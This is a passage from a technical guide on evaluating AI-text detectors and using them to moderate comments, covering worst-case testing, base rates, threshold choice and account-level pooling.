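Among prompted models used as detectors, the one with the highest average F1 may not have the highest minimum. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean F1 (99.2%) but scored only 93.9% on its own texts. GPT-5.5 averaged 98.9% and never fell below 98.3%, so it is the better choice for someone who expects the poster to choose the generator. The lowest of the 120 results for detectors from 2026 was 66.3%, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro on texts by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

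Holding out a whole model family may also be an easier test than it appears. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but frontier models usually attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude and those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. If a detector was trained on Claude's texts, Kimi K3's may therefore be fairly similar to its training data.

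### Generators with fewer restrictions

Some open models circulate in versions with fewer built-in restrictions on their output. In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) compared nine tweet generators, including five of these less restricted versions. They trained detectors for each generator and used the same human tweets throughout. Precision and recall were lower for the less restricted versions, and recall fell most on one version of Mistral and one of Qwen2.

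Since the human tweets never changed, the drop must come from the machine tweets. The missing restrictions may not have caused it, because the people who made these versions also trained them on different data. The test sets were also small. With 443 machine tweets, a recall near 90% has a margin of error of about ±2.8 points.

The explanation is plausible, however. Only about 3.5% of Dawkins and colleagues' human tweets contained a swear word, but their base generators produced swear words so rarely that finding one was almost proof of a human author. The fine-tuned generators produced them about as often as people do, so swearing no longer helped tell the two apart. A detector trained only against standard models will learn to rely on such clues.

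### The computational Turing test

The detector did somewhat better in the "computational Turing test" by Pagan and colleagues. Their best combinations of prompting and fine-tuning usually lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by about ten points, to between 75% and 85% for the hardest generators. After a further step aimed directly at fooling a classifier, accuracy was still about 70 to 80%, and it never fell to the 50% expected from random guessing.

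Pagan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the generator had mixed effects, which seems to contradict Dawkins and colleagues. The starting models may explain the difference. Fine-tuning mostly helped instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to behave as assistants, and it made some of the others easier to detect. All four of Dawkins and colleagues' base generators were instruction-tuned, so fine-tuning had an assistant style to remove. Pagan and colleagues also fine-tuned last, after adding examples and context to the prompt, which left less room for improvement.

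A model's size doesn't reliably predict how hard its text is to detect, either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote no more like a person than the smaller models did, although GPT-4o was the hardest to detect in the tweet study. A tester has to try several models, not just the largest, to find the worst case.

Like the 71.6%, these figures come from classifiers trained on matching replies. A site that doesn't have such replies should expect lower accuracy.

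### Edited text

Posters may also alter a generator's output before posting it, and many studies test detectors on altered machine text. Shill and Nandi argue that the tester must make the same edits to the human text. People also use software such as grammar correctors on their own writing, and a detector that reacts to the edit itself will flag human comments edited this way too.

They define two versions of AUROC. If *S* is the detector's score, *H* the original human texts, and *H*ₐ and *M*ₐ the human and machine texts after edit *a*, then

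one-sided AUROC = AUROC(*S*(*H*), *S*(*M*ₐ))

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(*S*(*H*ₐ), *S*(*M*ₐ))

Researchers applied various edits to two collections of text and scored them with nine detectors, which gave 162 combinations of detector and edit. When only the machine text was edited, detection seemed to improve in 39 combinations, 31 of them significantly. When the human text was edited too, none improved significantly. In one case, editing only the machine text raised AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996, while editing both lowered it to 0.576. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the original human texts, that detector flagged 98% of the edited human texts. For some combinations, the figure was 100%.

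Editing every human text is an extreme test, since only some people's comments will have gone through a given change. If a share *e* of human comments has, the overall false alarm rate is

(1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × *f*ₐ

where *f* and *f*ₐ are the rates for unedited and edited comments. With *f* = 1%, *f*ₐ = 98% and *e* = 2%, the overall rate is 2.9%, nearly three times what the site planned for. A builder should estimate *e* from the site's own comments.

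Cleaning the text before scoring completely reversed some edits but had no effect on others. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of generator changed the results more than any edit did, so a builder with limited time should vary the generator first.

### Are the worst cases contrived?

One could object that researchers can always construct a setting in which a detector fails, and that few people posting machine comments put in that much effort. This is a fair criticism of some tests, such as the one in which Go and colleagues altered comments so heavily that they looked odd.

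Fine-tuning, by contrast, is cheap and leaves the text readable. It cost Dawkins and colleagues between 3 cents and $26 per generator and took ten minutes to three hours. They assumed a poster who wants the text to sound like Twitter and did not study deliberate evasion, so a determined opponent might push detection below 71.6%.

It is unclear how many real campaigns do this. Dawkins and colleagues generated all the machine posts themselves from a few prompts, and they point out that collecting real ones would first require a way to detect them. The evidence that campaigns are careless has the same problem, because the known campaigns are the ones that somebody caught.

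Some evidence comes from posts that weren't written to test detectors. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) ran two existing detectors, one of them trained on MultiSocial, on Fox8-23, a set of social media posts collected "in the wild". Both were nearly perfect on the kind of data they had trained on but much less accurate on Fox8-23.

The objection holds if a site only wants to know how much of today's machine text it catches. If most of that text comes from people using a standard chatbot, an average weighted by actual use is the right figure. That average doesn't show that machine comments are detectable in general, because posters can switch generators when the site starts removing their comments.

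### What low accuracy leaves open

A low score in the worst-case setting applies only to the detectors tested, and a better detector may exist. Dawkins and colleagues used a single type of encoder, trained on a few thousand posts per class. A stronger model might do better, but more data of the same kind may not help much, since they found no significant difference between 3,000 and 6,000 training posts per class where they compared the two.

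*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* shows how much the choice of detector can matter. On the same sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones. Those documents averaged 751 words, so it is an open question whether current models could detect a fine-tuned generator's tweets as well.

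A low score for single posts also leaves open whether a site could identify an account from many of them.

### Choosing the settings in advance

The minimum score depends on which settings count as realistic, so the builder should write them down before testing. A reasonable rule is to include a setting if a poster could afford it today and the comments read normally and express the intended message. The last condition matters because Pagan and colleagues' less detectable replies also differed more from what the real user had said. To support a general claim about comments, the list should include current models from several families, at least one less restricted model, at least one generator fine-tuned on real comments, and more than one kind of prompt.

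Small decisions can change the result considerably. If Dawkins and colleagues had left the links and @mentions in the tweets, their lowest accuracy would have been 79.2% instead of 71.6%. Either choice is defensible, but a builder who sees both numbers before choosing can pick the higher one.

The report should give the minimum, mean and spread, and name the worst setting. Across the 28 tweet settings, machine recall at a 1% false alarm rate ranged from 12.2% to 100%, with a mean of 64.0%. The lowest recall, 12.2% (95% interval 10.6% to 14.1%), was for GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 tweets, where the detector caught about 165 of 1,351 machine posts. The threshold is also uncertain, because a measured false alarm rate of 1% on 1,351 human posts is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 1.6%.

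### Noise in a minimum

The lowest of many results is usually low partly by chance. Suppose that *k* settings all have the same true recall *r* and that the builder tests *n* machine comments in each. The expected minimum is then roughly

*r* − *c* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *c* is about 1.5 for 10 settings, 2.0 for 28 and 2.5 for 100. With a true recall of 90% and 100 comments per setting, the lowest of 28 results will be around 84% even though no setting is harder than the others.

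Differences between training runs add to this. Dawkins and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for ten variations on each tweet, then put the first variations in one test set, the second in another, and so on. The ten sets should be about equally hard, but accuracy ranged from 84.1% to 91.8%, with an average of 89.7%. With matching training data, they report 72.3% and 75.1% for GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 tweets, and 71.6% and 71.9% for the version fine-tuned on 2,000. The low minimum is therefore real, but it isn't certain which version is harder to detect.

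Retesting the lowest-scoring setting on a fresh batch of comments gives a score unaffected by the luck that may have put it last. Retesting the lowest three or four settings is better than retesting only one, since the true worst may not have come last the first time. Retraining the detector with several random seeds shows how much of the gap comes from random variation in training.

A builder who claims that recall is above 80% in every setting needs a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit above 80% in each one, but does not need to correct for the number of settings. If the claim is false, at least one setting has a true recall of 80% or less, and that setting has at most a 5% chance of passing. Someone who claims that the detector fails in some setting does need a correction such as Holm's, because among many settings one will probably look bad by chance.

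If the classifier's true recall is 90% in all 28 settings, the builder needs about 190 machine-written comments per setting, or about 5,300 in total, for an 80% chance that every setting passes. Allowing for uncertainty in the threshold would require more.

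## Setting a threshold and using the detector on a live comment section

A site that runs a detector has to choose the score above which it flags a comment. The most direct way is to decide what share of human comments it can accept flagging by mistake, then use the site's recent comments to find a threshold that stays within that share.

### From a tolerated false alarm rate to a threshold

Suppose the site tolerates a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The builder collects 10,000 recent comments from known human writers, scores them and sorts the scores. A threshold at the 51st-highest score flags the 50 comments above it, or 0.5% of the sample.

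That threshold has roughly an even chance of exceeding the limit on new comments, because the 10,000 comments are only a sample. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.5%, the builder needs a threshold that flags no more than 38 of the 10,000. With a sample of only 1,000 comments, the threshold could flag no more than one.

Setting the threshold on recent comments, on the assumption that nearly all are human, can make it too high. If 2% of the comments are machine-written and those score highest, the top 0.5% will all be machine-written. A threshold that flags only that 0.5% will catch just a quarter of the machine comments. This mistake protects human commenters, but the builder may wrongly conclude that the detector is weak.

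Comments from before ChatGPT avoid that problem but are out of date. A reasonable compromise is to set the threshold on recent comments from paid writers and long-standing users who agree to take part, then check it on a larger set of older comments. If the two false alarm rates differ a lot, the builder should find out why before flagging anyone.

### Why the best threshold for F1 is the wrong one

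Many builders instead keep the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set. A short calculation shows what that threshold does. Flagging one more comment, which has a probability *x* of being machine-written, adds an average of 2*x* to the numerator of the F1 formula and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if

*x* > F1 / 2

With a best F1 of 0.985, the optimal threshold therefore flags every comment that is at least 49% likely to be machine-written.

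That 49% applies to a test set with equal numbers of human and machine comments. On a site where 2% of comments are machine-written, the odds for the same comment are 49 times lower, so this threshold would flag borderline comments that have only about a 2% chance of being machine-written.

Maximising the gap between machine recall and the false alarm rate has the same drawback. The best threshold for that gap flags any kind of comment that is more common among machine comments than among human ones, however rare machine comments are on the site. Tuning the threshold for F1 on a realistic mix would be better, but the builder would need to know the machine share in advance and would still be accepting F1's trade-off between misses and false alarms.

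### Policy caps

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calls the tolerated error rate a "policy cap". Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains the idea for schools, publishers and employers. The institution chooses the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, and that rate determines the cut-off score. A cap also makes detectors easier to compare, because a false alarm rate of 1% means the same thing in two products even if a score of 0.8 does not.

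Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an old RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews, and had four language models write matching passages. The table shows the miss rates on Claude Opus 4's passages, which were the hardest for two of the commercial detectors to catch.

| Cap on false alarms | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
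| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% |

Pangram did best at every cap. GPTZero beat OriginalityAI at the 1% cap but lost to it at 5% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, GPTZero's miss rate jumped to 100% because it had scored about 0.7% of the human passages as high as machine passages. No threshold could separate them, so GPTZero could meet that cap only by flagging nothing.

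The last row is less strict than it looks. Pangram had a single false alarm among 1,992 passages, which is a rate of 0.05%, and the 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.01% to 0.28%.

Most of these passages are also much longer than comments. Half are novel excerpts, which average 967 words. Jabarian and Imas therefore ran a separate test on the roughly 160 human-written passages of fewer than 50 words. They left out OriginalityAI because it rejected some of these passages as too short.

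| Passages under 50 words | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms, Amazon reviews | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| False alarms, restaurant reviews | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Misses, Amazon reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5% | 13.4% |
| Misses, restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7% | 20.0% |

Pangram's results are good for such short texts. But its false alarm rate over all the short passages works out at about 1.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%, so the test can't show whether it would meet a 0.5% cap on comments. (The machine passages may also have been easier than real comments. One of the printed examples is a polite refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to write the text.)

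A false-positive cap that holds on one collection of human texts can fail badly on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an open version of Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. They then ran the detector on web pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost no page contained text from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. This variation is the main reason to set the threshold on the site's own comments.

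### How many flags are right

The Korean detector XDAC shows what happens to a high test score when machine comments are rare. Its machine recall was 99.3% and its false alarm rate 2.6%. With machine share *p*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the error rates stay the same, every 100,000 comments give these results:

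| Machine share | Machine comments caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 49,650 | 1,300 | 97% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 9,930 | 2,340 | 81% | 0.89 |
| 2% | 1,986 | 2,548 | 44% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 993 | 2,574 | 28% | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 2,597 | 4% | 0.07 |

At a machine share of 2%, more than half of the flagged comments are human, although the detector misses almost nothing.

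Rearranging the formula gives the false alarm rate that a site needs for a chosen precision *P*:

*f* = *pr*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *p*)*P*)

If 2% of comments are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of them, 90% precision requires a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. If only 0.1% are machine-written, the rate has to be 0.01%, and confirming that would take about 30,000 known human comments without a single false alarm.

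A precision figure from a validation set is therefore hard to apply elsewhere. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the run-up to the US election, used a detector that favours precision over recall to avoid flagging legitimate users. Its precision was between 0.87 and 0.97 on the validation set, but could be much lower on the platform if a smaller share of the text there is machine-written.

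Each catch also costs more when machine comments are rare. Jabarian and Imas calculate the cost per catch by dividing the fee per passage by machine recall, which for Pangram comes to about 0.17 cents for short passages. But a site also has to pay to score the human comments, so if 2% of comments were machine-written, each machine comment caught would cost about 8 cents.

### The 108,132 flags on Naver

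Go and colleagues ran XDAC on 5.24 million comments that readers posted on Naver, South Korea's leading news platform, between January 2023 and August 2024. XDAC flagged 108,132 of them, or 2.1%.

With a false alarm rate of 2.6%, the detector would have flagged about 136,000 comments even if people had written all of them. The actual count is lower, so it can't show by itself that any of the comments were machine-written. It suggests that the false alarm rate on Naver was below 2.6%, but not how far below. The table shows what the count would mean at different false alarm rates, assuming recall was still 99.3%.

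| False alarm rate on Naver | Machine comments | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 109,000 | 100% |
| 1.0% | about 57,000 | 52% |
| 1.5% | about 30,000 | 28% |
| 2.0% | about 3,400 | 3% |

A difference of half a point in the false alarm rate, from 1.5% to 2.0%, removes almost 90% of the estimated machine comments.

Go and colleagues then kept the quarter of flagged comments with the highest scores and called these 27,029 comments likely to be machine-written. Precision is probably higher in this group, since a stricter threshold usually removes more false alarms than correct detections. But the size of the group follows from the decision to keep a quarter, so it would have been about 27,000 even if every flag had been a mistake.

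*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) similarly labels comments as LLM-assisted if their "human" score is below the 30th percentile. This can help compare the style of low-scoring and high-scoring comments. But the rule labels 30% of the sample whatever the true share of LLM-assisted comments is, so the 30% is not an estimate of that share.

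The high-scoring Naver comments also contained phrases and repetition patterns like those of known machine comments. This adds little evidence that machines wrote them, because XDAC learned to flag comments with those patterns, so human comments it flags by mistake will tend to have them too.

Grouping the flags by user ID is more informative, because many flags on one account are harder to explain by chance than the same number spread over thousands of users. Go and colleagues found accounts that they suspected of using language models extensively, and reported their findings to Naver, which acknowledged them as significant. Many flags on one account could still come from a person whose style resembles the machine comments, and Go and colleagues acknowledge that they had no verified labels for real comments.

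Running XDAC on Naver comments from 2021 would be a useful check. If it also flagged 2.1% of those, the later flags would be weak evidence of machine writing, while a rate of 0.5% would make them much more convincing. The same check would work for the stricter threshold that produced the 27,029 figure.

### Correcting the count for both error rates

The flag rate *q* on a site is the sum of caught machine comments and false alarms, *q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for the machine share gives

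*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It doesn't identify which comments are machine-written, but it can make a detector useful for estimating their share even when individual flags are too unreliable to act on.

For Naver, the formula gives (2.06 − 2.6) / (99.3 − 2.6), or −0.55%. A share can't be negative, so at least one input must be wrong. The test set had 5,000 human comments, so the false alarm rate has a sampling margin of about ±0.46 points. That is smaller than the 0.54-point gap between 2.06 and 2.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The false alarm rate probably differed between the test set and Naver.

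*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for a similar calculation on three platforms. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and the CISPA security research centre in Germany, fine-tuned a detector on texts by 12 generators. They ran it on 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments from January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit). They also measured its false alarm rate on human-written texts from each platform. The last two columns below apply the formula with an assumed recall of 98%, in line with the detector's benchmark F1 of 0.980.

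| Platform | Flag rate, start | Flag rate, end | False alarm rate | Corrected share, start | Corrected share, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% | −0.1% | 36.6% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% | 0.7% | 38.9% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% | −0.4% | 0.8% |

The rise on Medium and Quora is far too large for a small change in false alarms to explain. On Reddit, the rise is 1.14 points, and a change in how people write or what they discuss could increase false alarms by that much. The raw figures therefore don't show that the machine share of Reddit comments nearly doubled.

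Recall matters more where the share of machine-written text is high. If the detector catches only 70% of the machine-written articles on Medium, the corrected share is 52% instead of 37%. On Reddit, the same change in recall would raise the estimate only from 0.8% to 1.1%, so when machine comments are rare, it is more important to measure the false alarm rate accurately.

Companies that sell detectors or marketing services often publish the share of text a detector flagged without giving its error rates on the same kind of text. That figure can suggest where to look, but it isn't an estimate of how much of the text is machine-written. Visokay and colleagues make the same criticism of a Pew Research Center analysis of web pages, which reports the share flagged by one detector, so its results include that detector's errors.

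### When the error rates shift

The correction works only if *r* and *f* are right for the comments on the site. In the web-page study, the detector flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, though the true machine-written share was close to zero. Using the benchmark false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 72%, the correction would put that share at 39%.

Visokay and colleagues avoided this by treating nearly all flags on the old pages as false alarms. They estimated separate false-alarm rates by language, text length, domain type and how well linked the site was. To check the assumption, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

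They also allowed the error rates to change once after 2021. In their model, a false alarm rate of 4.5% could plausibly have moved to between about 3% and 7%, and the final result includes that uncertainty. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026.

Recall is harder to estimate because there is no collection of live pages known to be machine-written. On different benchmarks, the detector's recall in English ranged from 66% to 100%. If recall on the live web falls while the machine share rises, the flag rate may not change, and Visokay and colleagues can tell these changes apart only by assuming that recall didn't shift much. Their estimate also excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, so it can't be applied to individual comments.

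*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compares average detector scores instead of setting a threshold. It takes the change in average score from 2021–22 to 2024–25 in advice forums such as r/legaladvice and subtracts the change in hobby forums such as r/knitting. If a detector always gives one forum's writers higher scores, that bias is the same in both periods and cancels out.

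The study converts the remaining change into a share of comments by dividing it by the average gap between known machine and human comments. On 223,775 comments, Binoculars gave a change of −0.5 percentage points, with an interval of −3.0 to +2.2, so there was no sign that machine comments had increased more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums.

The machine share of posts in advice forums rose by about 2 to 3 points relative to hobby forums. The comparison with hobby forums was important because the average score for posts, as opposed to comments, fell in every group of forums, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have suggested that machine writing had declined.

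This method can't measure the total machine share, only how much more it rose in one group than in another. It also doesn't correct for changes in who writes in a forum. Converting a rise in score into a rise in machine share depends on the generator, because Fast-DetectGPT's gap between human and machine comments was 1.15 score units for GPT-4o but 0.20 for GLM-5.2. A rise of 0.05 units could therefore mean that the machine share grew by 4 percentage points or by 25.

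### Pooling comments from one account

An account with many comments gives the detector more evidence. Suppose a site flags an account if at least 5 of its latest 20 comments are flagged. If each comment has a probability *x* of being flagged, independently of the others, the account's probability is

Σ C(20, *j*) × *x*^*j* × (1 − *x*)^(20 − *j*), summed from *j* = 5 to 20

where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* comments out of 20. For a human account with a false alarm rate of 2.6% per comment, this comes to about 0.01%. For a fully machine-run account whose comments the detector catches only half the time, it is about 99%.

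Pooling an account's posts could help even against the fine-tuned tweet generators. In the worst setting that Dawkins and colleagues tested, the detector caught 12.2% of machine posts at a false alarm rate of 1%. If it checked 100 independent posts per account and flagged the account when at least five of them were flagged, it would catch 99.6% of machine-run accounts and wrongly flag 0.3% of human ones.

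The real gain is smaller because errors cluster by writer. A person who writes formally today will probably write formally tomorrow, and Chambers and Kelley found that false alarm rates can differ even between groups of forums. Suppose the detector has a false alarm rate of 30% for 1% of human commenters and 2.3% for the rest. The average is still 2.6%, but the rule of five flags in 20 wrongly flags 0.77% of human accounts, nearly 60 times as many as before, and almost all of them belong to that 1%.

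This makes a large difference when machine-run accounts are rare. If they are 0.1% of all accounts, about 88% of flagged accounts would be machine-run if the detector's errors were independent, but only 11% if the errors were clustered. The builder should therefore measure the account-level false alarm rate by applying the rule to several thousand accounts that each posted at least 20 comments before ChatGPT was released.

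The rule also has to account for the number of comments. With a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, a person who has written 400 comments can expect about ten false alarms, so a rule of "five flags ever" would catch nearly every prolific commenter. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a system for finding social media bots, instead summarises all the detector scores for a user's tweets by their mean, spread, maximum and minimum, and the share above a cut-off. A separate classifier then combines these figures with other information about the account. The mean and the share are fairly safe to compare between users, but the maximum tends to rise with the number of tweets.

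People who run such accounts can make them harder to detect by mixing in human-written comments. If half of an account's comments are human-written and the detector catches half of the rest, the five-in-20 rule flags the account only about 64% of the time. They can also avoid the rule completely by spreading a campaign over accounts that post once or twice each.

Requiring two detectors to agree is another way to pool evidence, but it can remove correct flags along with false alarms. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and Binoculars jointly flagged only 0.3%, about the share expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both flags would thus have removed most false alarms. But the researchers also estimated, using a statistical model, that Binoculars flagged machine-written pages hardly more often than human ones,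 so the requirement would have removed most correct flags too.

### Finding campaigns instead of accounts

A campaign with many short-lived accounts may still leave a pattern across the site. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) scores single messages and then looks for concentrations of flags by user, time window and topic. To test the method, Grimme inserted small campaigns of GPT-written messages into real message streams. RoBERTa was the best of the detectors tried, and the method recovered clear campaign patterns.

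On posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it showed growing amounts of flagged content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. These results are less certain than the experiment's, because nobody knows which election posts were machine-written. False alarms also cluster by topic. Tseng and colleagues' detectors wrongly flagged 15% of the human comments on one Dutch news article and 2% on another. A site that looked only at flag rates might have mistaken the first article for the target of a campaign. Comparing a topic's flag rate with the rates for similar topics from before ChatGPT helps, though a new topic may have no close match.

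Evidence that doesn't depend on a comment's wording is valuable. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* detects campaigns from coordinated posting rather than the features of individual accounts. It argues that people who are paid or told to post have little reason to vary their behaviour between the accounts they control. Language models make it easy to vary the wording, so searches for copied text may become less effective, but operators still have to coordinate when and where their accounts post.

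*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* looked for coordinated accounts and used a text detector to describe what they were promoting. A site can likewise run the detector only on accounts that already look suspicious for other reasons. If half of the comments from those accounts are machine-written, a flag from a detector with XDAC's error rates is right 97% of the time, compared with 44% when only 2% of comments are machine-written. This assumes that the detector doesn't falsely flag human-written comments from suspicious accounts unusually often.

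### What a flag should trigger

The precision a site needs depends on what it does with a flag. Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a machine comment and *h* the harm of doing the same to a human one. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*P* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If wrongly removing a comment does nine times as much harm as rightly removing one does good, precision has to exceed 90%.

Precision can be much lower when a moderator reviews the flags, because a mistaken flag mainly wastes the moderator's time. At XDAC's error rates and a machine share of 2%, 100,000 comments produce about 4,500 flags, which take 76 hours to review at one minute each. A threshold with 0.5% false alarms and 90% recall would produce about 2,300 flags, 79% of them correct.

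Rereading the comment is a weak check, because the raters in the Korean study judged two thirds of machine comments to be human. Moderators need information that the detector didn't use, such as the account's age, its posting times and whether other accounts made the same points within minutes.

A public label such as "probably AI-generated" requires more certainty, since it accuses the commenter in front of other readers. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it, according to Visokay and colleagues. The story's writer denied using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. A site can avoid some of this harm by asking the commenter privately first, or by ranking the comment lower until someone has checked it.

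One flag on one comment should not be enough for removal. The decision should also depend on the site's rules, because many people use a language model to translate or correct their comments. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false alarms would leave most of this light assistance unflagged, but a site that allows such assistance should test this on human comments edited with a language model. If the rules forbid fake support but not AI assistance, the moderator needs evidence of fake support, such as a group of coordinated accounts, and the detector's score can only add to that evidence.

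Anyone whose comment is removed should be able to appeal to a person. Successful appeals will undercount false alarms, though, because many people won't notice the removal or won't bother to object. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that sites can reset their thresholds as generators and detectors change. For a comment section, that means scoring a new set of comments known to be human-written every few months and raising the threshold if the false alarm rate exceeds the cap.
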